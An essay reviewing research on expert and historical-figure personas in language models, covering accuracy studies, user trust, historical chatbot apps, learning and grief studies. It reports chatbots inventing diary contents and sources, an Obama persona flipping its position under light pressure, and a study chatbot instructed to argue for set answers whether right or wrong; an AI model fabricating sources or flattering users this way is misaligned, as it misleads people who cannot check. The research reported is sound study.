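Researchers have tested unnamed experts much more carefully than famous ones. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects. None of the 162 roles they tried, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and friend, did significantly better than asking the question with no role. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't. Telling a model "You are talking to a lawyer" also worked slightly better than telling it "You are a lawyer", which counts somewhat against the idea that the benefit comes from taking on the expert's role.

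The best-known negative result comes from *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*, a 2025 report from Wharton Generative AI Labs. In one comparison, summarized by Romanov and Niederer, accuracy on the very hard science questions in GPQA Diamond was about 30% with or without a physics-expert persona. Guessing would score 25%, so this mainly shows that a job title doesn't supply knowledge a model lacks. It is weaker evidence about questions the model can nearly answer.

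*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Narrow specialists, such as "an expert in abstract algebra", improved average accuracy, while a broad "expert in math" had no significant effect. Each step towards a narrower speciality raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. But another model generated the specialist labels from each question, so a label like "properties of the ceiling function" also hints at how to solve the question. Expertise did not improve performance in physics or engineering, and sometimes reduced it.

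Expert personas can also make answers less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When playing a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one. Hu et al. suggest that a persona makes the model favor following instructions over recalling facts, but they don't test this directly.

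On open questions, personas change the style and depth of an answer more than its correctness. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark the answers out of 5. A generic expert persona raised the average mark for depth from 3.64 to 3.82, lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, and left accuracy unchanged at 4.05.

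Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on pairs of requests that initially differed only in a phrase such as "as a data scientist". The persona raised GPT-5.4's score for expert depth by 7.7 percentage points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 10.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed. The overall gain in depth remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for the answers being longer. Whether the answers became more correct depended on which model judged them. All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following explicit rules about the answer, such as its length or the words it must include.

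### A gain of 44 points

The strongest recent evidence that roles do help is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). They combined expert roles with step-by-step prompts on 20 models and seven benchmarks. The largest gain they report is 44 percentage points, for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each. Its score rose from 23.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 67.3% with a role.

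A score of 23.2% is barely above guessing, but the same model got about 86% of another set of maths problems right without any role. It could probably do the algebra, and the program that searched its replies for a letter from A to E was probably picking out the wrong one. The role prompt may therefore have improved the layout of the answer more than the mathematics. Something similar seems to have happened with unsuitable roles. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA as a poet, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the program often found no usable answer in the model's replies.

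Khan and colleagues also report only the best combination of role and position in the prompt. For most models, they tried two preset roles in three positions and compared the best of those six scores with the scores from two ordinary prompts. If all eight scores differed only by luck, a role prompt would score highest in three quarters of cases. Role prompts beat both ordinary prompts in about two thirds of cases, so the count is no evidence that roles help in general, though some of the individual gains may still be real.

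GPT-4.1's score on AQuA depended heavily on the choice of role. It scored 82.7% with the best preset role and 80.3% with the plain question, a difference of six questions out of 254. When it chose its own role, it scored 68.5%.

### Three things a name could do

A famous name might change only the tone of an answer. It might draw out ability the model already had by steering it towards the kind of text good physicists write. Or it might lower accuracy, because the model is playing someone who knew less than it does.

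For current models, the evidence favours a broad version of the first possibility, in which presentation includes depth and organisation as well as voice. Changes in accuracy are mostly small and hard to predict. This is inferred from results for unnamed experts, though, and a name like Feynman carries far more information than "physicist".

That information could draw out ability in some cases. Feynman's name might lead a model to use his method of adding up every path a particle could take, which would help on a problem that suits it, but naming the method in the prompt would presumably do the same. The case for hidden ability was stronger in 2023, when models often answered without working through a problem. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that every persona improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science. An expert in the right subject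 helped no more than a random persona, so Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text in the prompt. Both models were fairly small, and there are still few tests of the strongest reasoning models.

There is some evidence that models will play down their knowledge. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that each step down in a persona's education lowered scores by about 0.7 points. Khan and colleagues found that changing "expert" to "amateur" usually lowered scores, but so did changing it to "top". They tested these changes in the role and position that had scored best for each model with "expert", which probably favored that word.

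The accuracy lost by role-playing a historical figure should depend on how faithfully the model plays the part. Sturgeon's prompted personas rarely defended their period's errors, so a bare "You are Lord Kelvin" might reduce accuracy only slightly. But a prompt that limited the model to the knowledge of 1862 would make it badly wrong about the Earth's age. On the time-slit problem, even a perfectly faithful Feynman would lose little accuracy.

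### A cleaner experiment

No published test seems to compare a named scientist with an unnamed expert on the same problems. *Role-Play Paradox in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a "Famous Scientist" role but doesn't name the scientist. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested 12 ordinary first names, such as Gustavo and Yumi, without any expertise attached. Irrelevant details, including names and favourite colours, lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. Any name might have an effect, so a test of Feynman's name needs an invented name for comparison.

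The prompts could be as simple as these:

| Condition | Opening of the prompt | What comparison with the next row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Famous name | You are Richard Feynman, a physicist who studies light and matter | What the model associates with Feynman |
| Invented name | You are Leonard Hartmann, a physicist who studies light and matter | The effect of having a name |
| No name | You are a physicist who studies light and matter | The effect of the expert role |
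| No role | The problem alone | |

The problems should be new, so that the model can't recall the answers, and shouldn't resemble ones that Feynman famously solved, because his name would hint at the method. Some should need only physics he knew, and others should depend on later discoveries. If the name draws out ability, the model should do better as Feynman than as Hartmann on the older physics. If the model limits itself to what Feynman knew, it should do worse as Feynman on the newer physics. If the name changes only the tone, the model should score about the same in either role on both kinds of problem.

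Every condition needs the same limits on reasoning and answer length. A model may still reason or write more under one name than another, so the researchers should record how much it does of each and compare scores at several limits. They should also mark the physics separately from instruction-following. Otherwise a persona that breaks an explicit rule about what the answer may contain, as Ji's often did, will look worse at physics than it is.

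The test has to be large, because the likely effect is small. Suppose the model solves *b* problems only as Feynman and *c* problems only as Hartmann, out of *n* in total. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

(b − c)/n and √(b + c)/n

If the two names gave different results on a tenth of 2,000 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, and a true difference of 2 points would usually be detectable. With only 254 problems, as in AQuA, the standard error would be about 2 points, as large as the difference itself.

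To find out what the whiteboard contributed, researchers could run each condition both as a conversation between two physicists and as one person working alone. Nobody should correct the algebra. If a follow-up is necessary, it should always be the same neutral request to check the work, since a specific hint like Van Buren's suggestion about frequency would give the model part of the solution.

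## Users who meet a famous name: trust, learning and error

Putting Feynman's name in a prompt may do little to improve the accuracy of a model's answers, but it could change how readily people believe them. Someone who puts a question to "Feynman" usually knows less physics than he did and less about him than a historian does, so they may struggle to notice a wrong answer, and even more to notice a correct answer that Feynman would never have given.

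### Himmler's apology

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a 25-year-old software engineer at Amazon, released Historical Figures, an app that used OpenAI's technology to imitate more than 20,000 people from the past. Apple's store listed the app under education for anyone over nine, and users could unlock the imitation of Adolf Hitler for 500 of the app's coins.

The app went viral for its long and often controversial list of characters, and users posted whitewashed conversations with its high-ranking Nazis. According to an article on the history site Bunk, the persona of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Holocaust, said that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he regretted them. The real Himmler told SS officers in 1943 that the killing of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. The persona's remorse is an anachronism of values, which a reader looking only for modern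 words or inventions would miss.

The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* quotes a critic named Cooper, who doubted that the app's Henry Ford would ever be honest with students about his antisemitism. Ford is a more complicated case than Himmler because he signed a public apology in 1927, during a libel suit. A contrite Ford could be roughly right for 1928 but badly wrong for 1922, and the app didn't specify what year its characters were speaking from.

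A safety filter is part of the explanation. Chadda said he dropped any reply he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, according to NDTV's *AI app faces backlash*. If the software discards a Himmler persona's hateful replies, users see only the mild ones. The filter can't explain the apology, because the model still had to write it. The model's training to be inoffensive probably contributed. The chatbot version of Peter Singer had a much milder form of the same fault, backing away from confrontation at crucial points.

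Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, objected more broadly in Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* that ChatGPT "blackboxes its sources" and gives one narrative where historians would give several. Both complaints apply to any chatbot that answers without citations. A persona adds another problem, because a first-person answer looks like testimony. Readers expect Ford's account of himself to be one-sided, so they may treat the one-sidedness as evidence about Ford when it comes from the filter.

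Chadda himself told Rolling Stone that ChatGPT's mixture of confidence and inaccuracy was a "dangerous combination". The app's homepage also warned that the app used limited data to guess what conversations might have been like. That warning is accurate, but it doesn't help users tell which sentences are guesses.

### An Obama who agreed with his critics

Education Week later published a more careful test of a single character. One of its reporters, who had covered US education policy from 2006 to early 2019, including all of Barack Obama's presidency, questioned an Obama chatbot about his record on schools and checked each answer.

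The chatbot gave twelve answers. By the reporter's account, six of them repeated what critics of Obama or his policies had said and did not match his own views. Asked why he had opposed the Every Student Succeeds Act, the chatbot supplied reasons, and then claimed that he had signed it while expressing disappointment. Obama had supported the law and called it a "Christmas miracle". (The question was a deliberate trick, like the altered facts in the Harry Potter tests.)

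The chatbot also reversed its position under very light pressure. It first said Obama had been too hands-off with Race to the Top, his main grant programme for schools. When the reporter replied that people had accused Obama of being too rigid, it said he had gone too far and should not have imposed his values on the states. A Kelvin persona would make the same mistake if it adopted Perry's objection as soon as somebody mentioned it.

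Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, suggested to the reporter that when a model lacks enough material on a question, it fills in what other people said, and that here those people were critics. This resembles Thomas's argument that text about a famous person outweighs text by them, and the Obama answers fit that argument better than Thomas's Hamilton examples do. But the first question asked what Obama would do differently, which could prompt any agreeable chatbot to express regret, so this case can't show whether the answers came from critics' writing or from the wording of the question.

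Both episodes are old, and a current model would very probably know that Obama supported the law. But finding the subtler errors would still take years of experience with the subject, which the students companies design these characters for don't have.

### How the products present themselves now

Marketing for historical chatbots still makes bold claims. SimilarLabs' *Hello History*, a software directory listing that was online in 2026, invites users to discuss the Napoleonic Wars "with Napoleon himself". It lists more than 200,000 downloads, 5 million messages and 5,000 teachers who use the app in class. These promotional figures work out at about 25 messages per download, which suggests that many people try a few conversations and leave.

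World History Encyclopedia's chat tool has no character and draws only on the site's own reviewed articles and on CORE, a large collection of open-access research papers. *Exploring History Through AI*, a school's account of its fifth-grade class, describes pupils who interviewed AI versions of historical figures for biography projects and then compared the answers with primary sources. The pupils were supposed to doubt the character as a source, which is much safer than treating it as Napoleon himself.

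### Leonardo and his journal

In *Living memories* (2023), the best-known study in favour of such characters, Pataranutaporn, Danry and colleagues built chatbots from the writings that people had left behind. They compared three ways of learning about Leonardo da Vinci: reading his journal, talking to the Leonardo character, and doing both. According to DaCosta's summary, people who did both scored significantly higher on learning and motivation than people who did only one.

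This is decent evidence that the character is useful as a companion to the journal, but not that it could replace the journal. It is weaker evidence that the persona itself helped, because people who used both the journal and the character had two sources instead of one and presumably went over some of the material twice. An ordinary chatbot that answered questions about the journal in the third person might have helped them just as much, and a study comparing it with the character would test this. The paper's abstract also uses the term "learning effectiveness", which could mean either test results or the learners' own impression of how much they had learned.

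That difference matters because enjoyment can rise while learning falls. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 people watched history videos with two kinds of AI-generated presenter. One was a person from the past with the viewer's own face and voice, and the other was a stranger. Viewers felt closer to the presenter who looked like them and more absorbed in the story, but their quiz scores were lower. In interviews, some suggested that the novelty and strangeness had distracted them from the history. The videos were recorded in advance and the presenters weren't famous, so the study is weak evidence about conversations with a simulated Darwin, but it is a good reason not to treat a motivation score as a measure of learning.

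There is still a reasonable case for historical characters. Most people will never read *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, and a persona that explained why Kelvin cared about underground temperatures might lead some of them to try. Readers can also ask a persona about whatever puzzles them, which they can't do with a printed page. The approach extends to less famous people too. DaCosta describes a chatbot version of Mary Sibley that its builders based on her extensive diaries, which few people would otherwise open.

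The main results of these studies don't show whether learners notice when a character is wrong. Researchers could measure this by planting a known number of false statements in a character's answers. Some would contradict modern knowledge and others would contradict what the person believed, and researchers would count how many of each kind learners challenge. Nearly everyone who hadn't read the sources would probably miss the second kind.

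### Twenty-two minutes with 1930

Talking with a model of the past can change people's beliefs about the past. For *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to talk with either Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, or GPT-5.5. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

The target was the "illusion of moral decline", the widespread belief that people used to be kinder and more honest than they are now. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned which model they had, chatted with it, and played a game in which they predicted its moral verdicts and reasons. One item, adapted from a 1936 opinion poll, was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband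 can support the household. After a final free conversation, participants repeated the ratings.

| | Talkie: before | Talkie: after | GPT-5.5: before | GPT-5.5: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Today minus 100 years ago | −0.80 | +0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Say people value morality less today than 100 years ago | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

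The perceived decline over a century disappeared among people who had talked to Talkie and hardly changed among those who had talked to GPT-5.5. The difference between the groups was 0.79 points, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.15. Participants' opinions of people today did not change, so the Talkie group had come to think less of the past.

Yakura and colleagues say this doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed, because Talkie extends a written record that over-represents people who could write and publish. They call "meeting the past" a metaphor, and they note that the two models differ in size, style and ability as well as date.

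The gap closed almost exactly to zero, but that doesn't show that the conversation corrected a mistake. The evidence that morality has stayed roughly constant comes from repeated opinion surveys, which began only in the 1930s, so nobody knows what the right score for 1926 would be. The participants also reached their new opinion rather indirectly. They mostly questioned Talkie about the rights of women, racial minorities and gay people, then lowered their ratings of how much people had valued kindness and honesty, even though someone with ugly views about who deserves a job can still value honesty.

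Two further results suggest that people drew conclusions beyond what they had learned. They lowered their ratings of people 20 years ago by more than the GPT-5.5 group did, although Talkie's training text ends about 75 years before that. The paper suggests that lowering their rating for 1930 led them to lower their ratings for the period since then too. People who predicted the model's verdicts better also did not change their minds more (the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero).

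Participants in one group knew they were talking to a model of the past, labelled "1930-AI", and this label may have contributed to the results. Yakura and colleagues suggest a comparison with the Talkie team's matched model, trained on modern web text, which would control for size and style. Researchers could test the label's effect by showing the same Talkie answers to two groups and telling only one that the model was historical.

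Even so, Talkie's users behaved more like historians than Hello History encourages its users to. They asked an average of 2.45 questions in the final conversation, compared with 1.66 in the GPT-5.5 group, and often pointed out that the model's answers supported equality in general but denied it to particular groups. They probably did this partly because nobody had asked them to admire the speaker.

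### When the user knew the person

One might expect users who knew the person being imitated well to insist on accuracy, and those who knew the person best are usually family. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) watched 16 bereaved people talk to chatbot versions of someone they had lost, usually a grandparent. Each participant briefly described the person, and GPT-4 wrote the replies, which a researcher checked and lightly edited. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them.

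*AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026), published in Science News in July, reported that participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. The errors that bothered them were in how the chatbot spoke. One man found that the chatbot had his stepfather's background right, but a single greeting his stepfather would never have used ruined the conversation for him. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment her grandmother had used, but objected to the other Spanish phrases.

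Some of the chatbot lines that moved people were generic. One participant wondered how the chatbot had come up with "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", which almost any caring relative might say. The experts who preferred a machine's general remarks about free will to Dennett's own argument made a similar mistake, though with much less emotion.

Grief is a special case, since a mourner may want comfort rather than a fact-check. The study is also small, and it didn't measure how many errors the chatbots made or how many the participants caught. Putting accuracy second is more worrying when the persona is a historical expert, because users know little about the original. A granddaughter can compare a chatbot with her memory of her grandparent's voice. Hardly anyone can do that for Kelvin, so a user who judges his persona by feel is comparing it with a general idea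 of a Victorian scientist.

Repeated use may weaken even the memories against which the granddaughter judges the chatbot. *Remember You* (2026), another study of people who use chatbots of the dead, found that emotionally powerful stories written by the AI gradually became more prominent in users' minds than their factual memories. If something similar happens with historical figures, a class that spends a term with a Lincoln chatbot could end up judging Lincoln's real letters by how well they match the chatbot.

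### The same answer under different names

None of this isolates the effect of a famous name. An experiment would have to keep the answer fixed and change only who appears to give it. Herbold's study of *Question Time* did this in a small way by putting real answers under the wrong panellists' names, but it measured whether the answers seemed authentic, not whether people believed them.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) comes close in design, though its AI assistant was not a historical expert or any other named person. Participants tried what they took to be a new assistant for Reddit, and all of them saw the same post, comments, usernames and scores. The researchers varied only two features of the assistant, including whether it performed one function or three, and then measured trust.

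*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a first experiment in which researchers instructed a chatbot to argue for a chosen answer whether or not it was correct, to build rapport, and never to change its position. They limited it to short, casual messages and conversations of up to five minutes. The instructions don't give the chatbot a famous identity, but adding one would be easy.

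Combining the two designs would give a direct test. Participants would read identical physics answers, half of them wrong, from "Richard Feynman", from an invented physicist or from a plain assistant, and decide whether to accept each one. A simple average of trust would be misleading here, because trusting correct answers more is a benefit. If *H* is the share of correct answers that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong ones, their ability to tell the two apart is

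d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Suppose that people accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones from the plain assistant, and 90% and 57% from Feynman. Then d′ is about 1.1 in both cases. The name has made people more willing to say yes without making them any better at judging, and they now accept 17 more wrong answers in every hundred.

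For each answer from a historical persona, researchers would have to ask users separately whether the original expert believed it and whether it is true. If an 1862 Kelvin persona says the Earth is about 98 million years old, users should believe that Kelvin thought so, but not that the Earth is that age. A single question about trust would combine these two judgments, so it could miss users who accept the figure as fact or who learn nothing about Kelvin because they reject both claims.

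### Citations, uncertainty and breaking character

The most common advice is to tie a character to documents. DaCosta collects recommendations that developers check replies against verified archives and have experts review them. Citations that users can open would go further by letting suspicious users do some of the checking.

A citation is only useful if the document exists and the person credited with it wrote it. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Jordan Sand describes asking three chatbots, with no persona, about a Japanese schoolgirl's wartime diary that he had translated and that isn't available online. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no such source, while ChatGPT and Gemini made up the contents. When he asked those two for sources, they added more invented details.

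Gemini's version opened with "Now begins our cave life". The phrase is genuine but comes from an unidentified soldier's diary. A user who searched for it would find it and might well be satisfied. Gemini also described the girl as moving from pride to "profound disillusionment", but the entry that Sand translated ends with her hoping to be as strong as the Japanese women who had killed themselves on Saipan. Like Himmler's apology, the invented diary replaced a view that disturbs modern readers with one they would like better. Sand hesitates to generalise from a single quick test.

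Restricting a model to a vetted collection, as World History Encyclopedia does, should prevent most inventions of this kind. But unless each citation included the passage's date, a model playing Kelvin in 1862 could still use a footnote from 1883, and one playing Lister could defend the carbolic spray with a passage from the wrong decade. Citations also support claims about what someone believed much better than claims about how he would have reasoned about a new question, for which only the premises can be cited.

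A persona's answers can involve two kinds of uncertainty, the historical figure's and the model's. Kelvin was unsure whether the Earth solidified 20 million or 400 million years ago, and the model may be unsure whether Kelvin ever discussed a topic. If the character voices both, users can't tell them apart, and the model's doubts will look like Kelvin's modesty. The model's uncertainty should therefore appear outside the character's speech, for instance as a label beside each sentence showing whether it is documented, inferred or made up. Developers could get a rough signal of which sentences are made up by regenerating the answer several times.

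The third proposal is for the system to step out of character. Manning's findings are a reason not to rely on this too heavily. When the chatbot introduced itself as speaking *about* a grandfather, several participants still addressed it as "grandpa", while nobody made the opposite mistake. Students might respect the distinction more, since mourners have an unusually strong wish to talk to the person, but a notice at the start of a conversation is probably easy to forget by the fifth reply.

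Breaking character at a specific answer should work better than a general notice, because the user learns which answer to distrust. It also deals with the problem that Chadda's filter created. If a user asked a Himmler character about his legacy and the character could not repeat what Himmler said in 1943, it could stop, and the software could report in the third person what he had said and when. The character would then neither repeat the hateful speech nor express invented remorse. Kelvin could defend his estimate of 98 million years in full, and the software could add the modern figure underneath.

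Users may prefer personas with fewer restrictions on what they can answer. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) describes tests of a museum installation with personas of workers from the past. One persona, Lars, was restricted in what he could answer, while another, Erik, could answer anything. Visitors asked about their feelings and daily lives, and Lars often had no answer, even about his favourite food or whether he had pets. Most of the testers preferred Erik, including the two museum professionals among them, who had warned about disinformation before talking to him.
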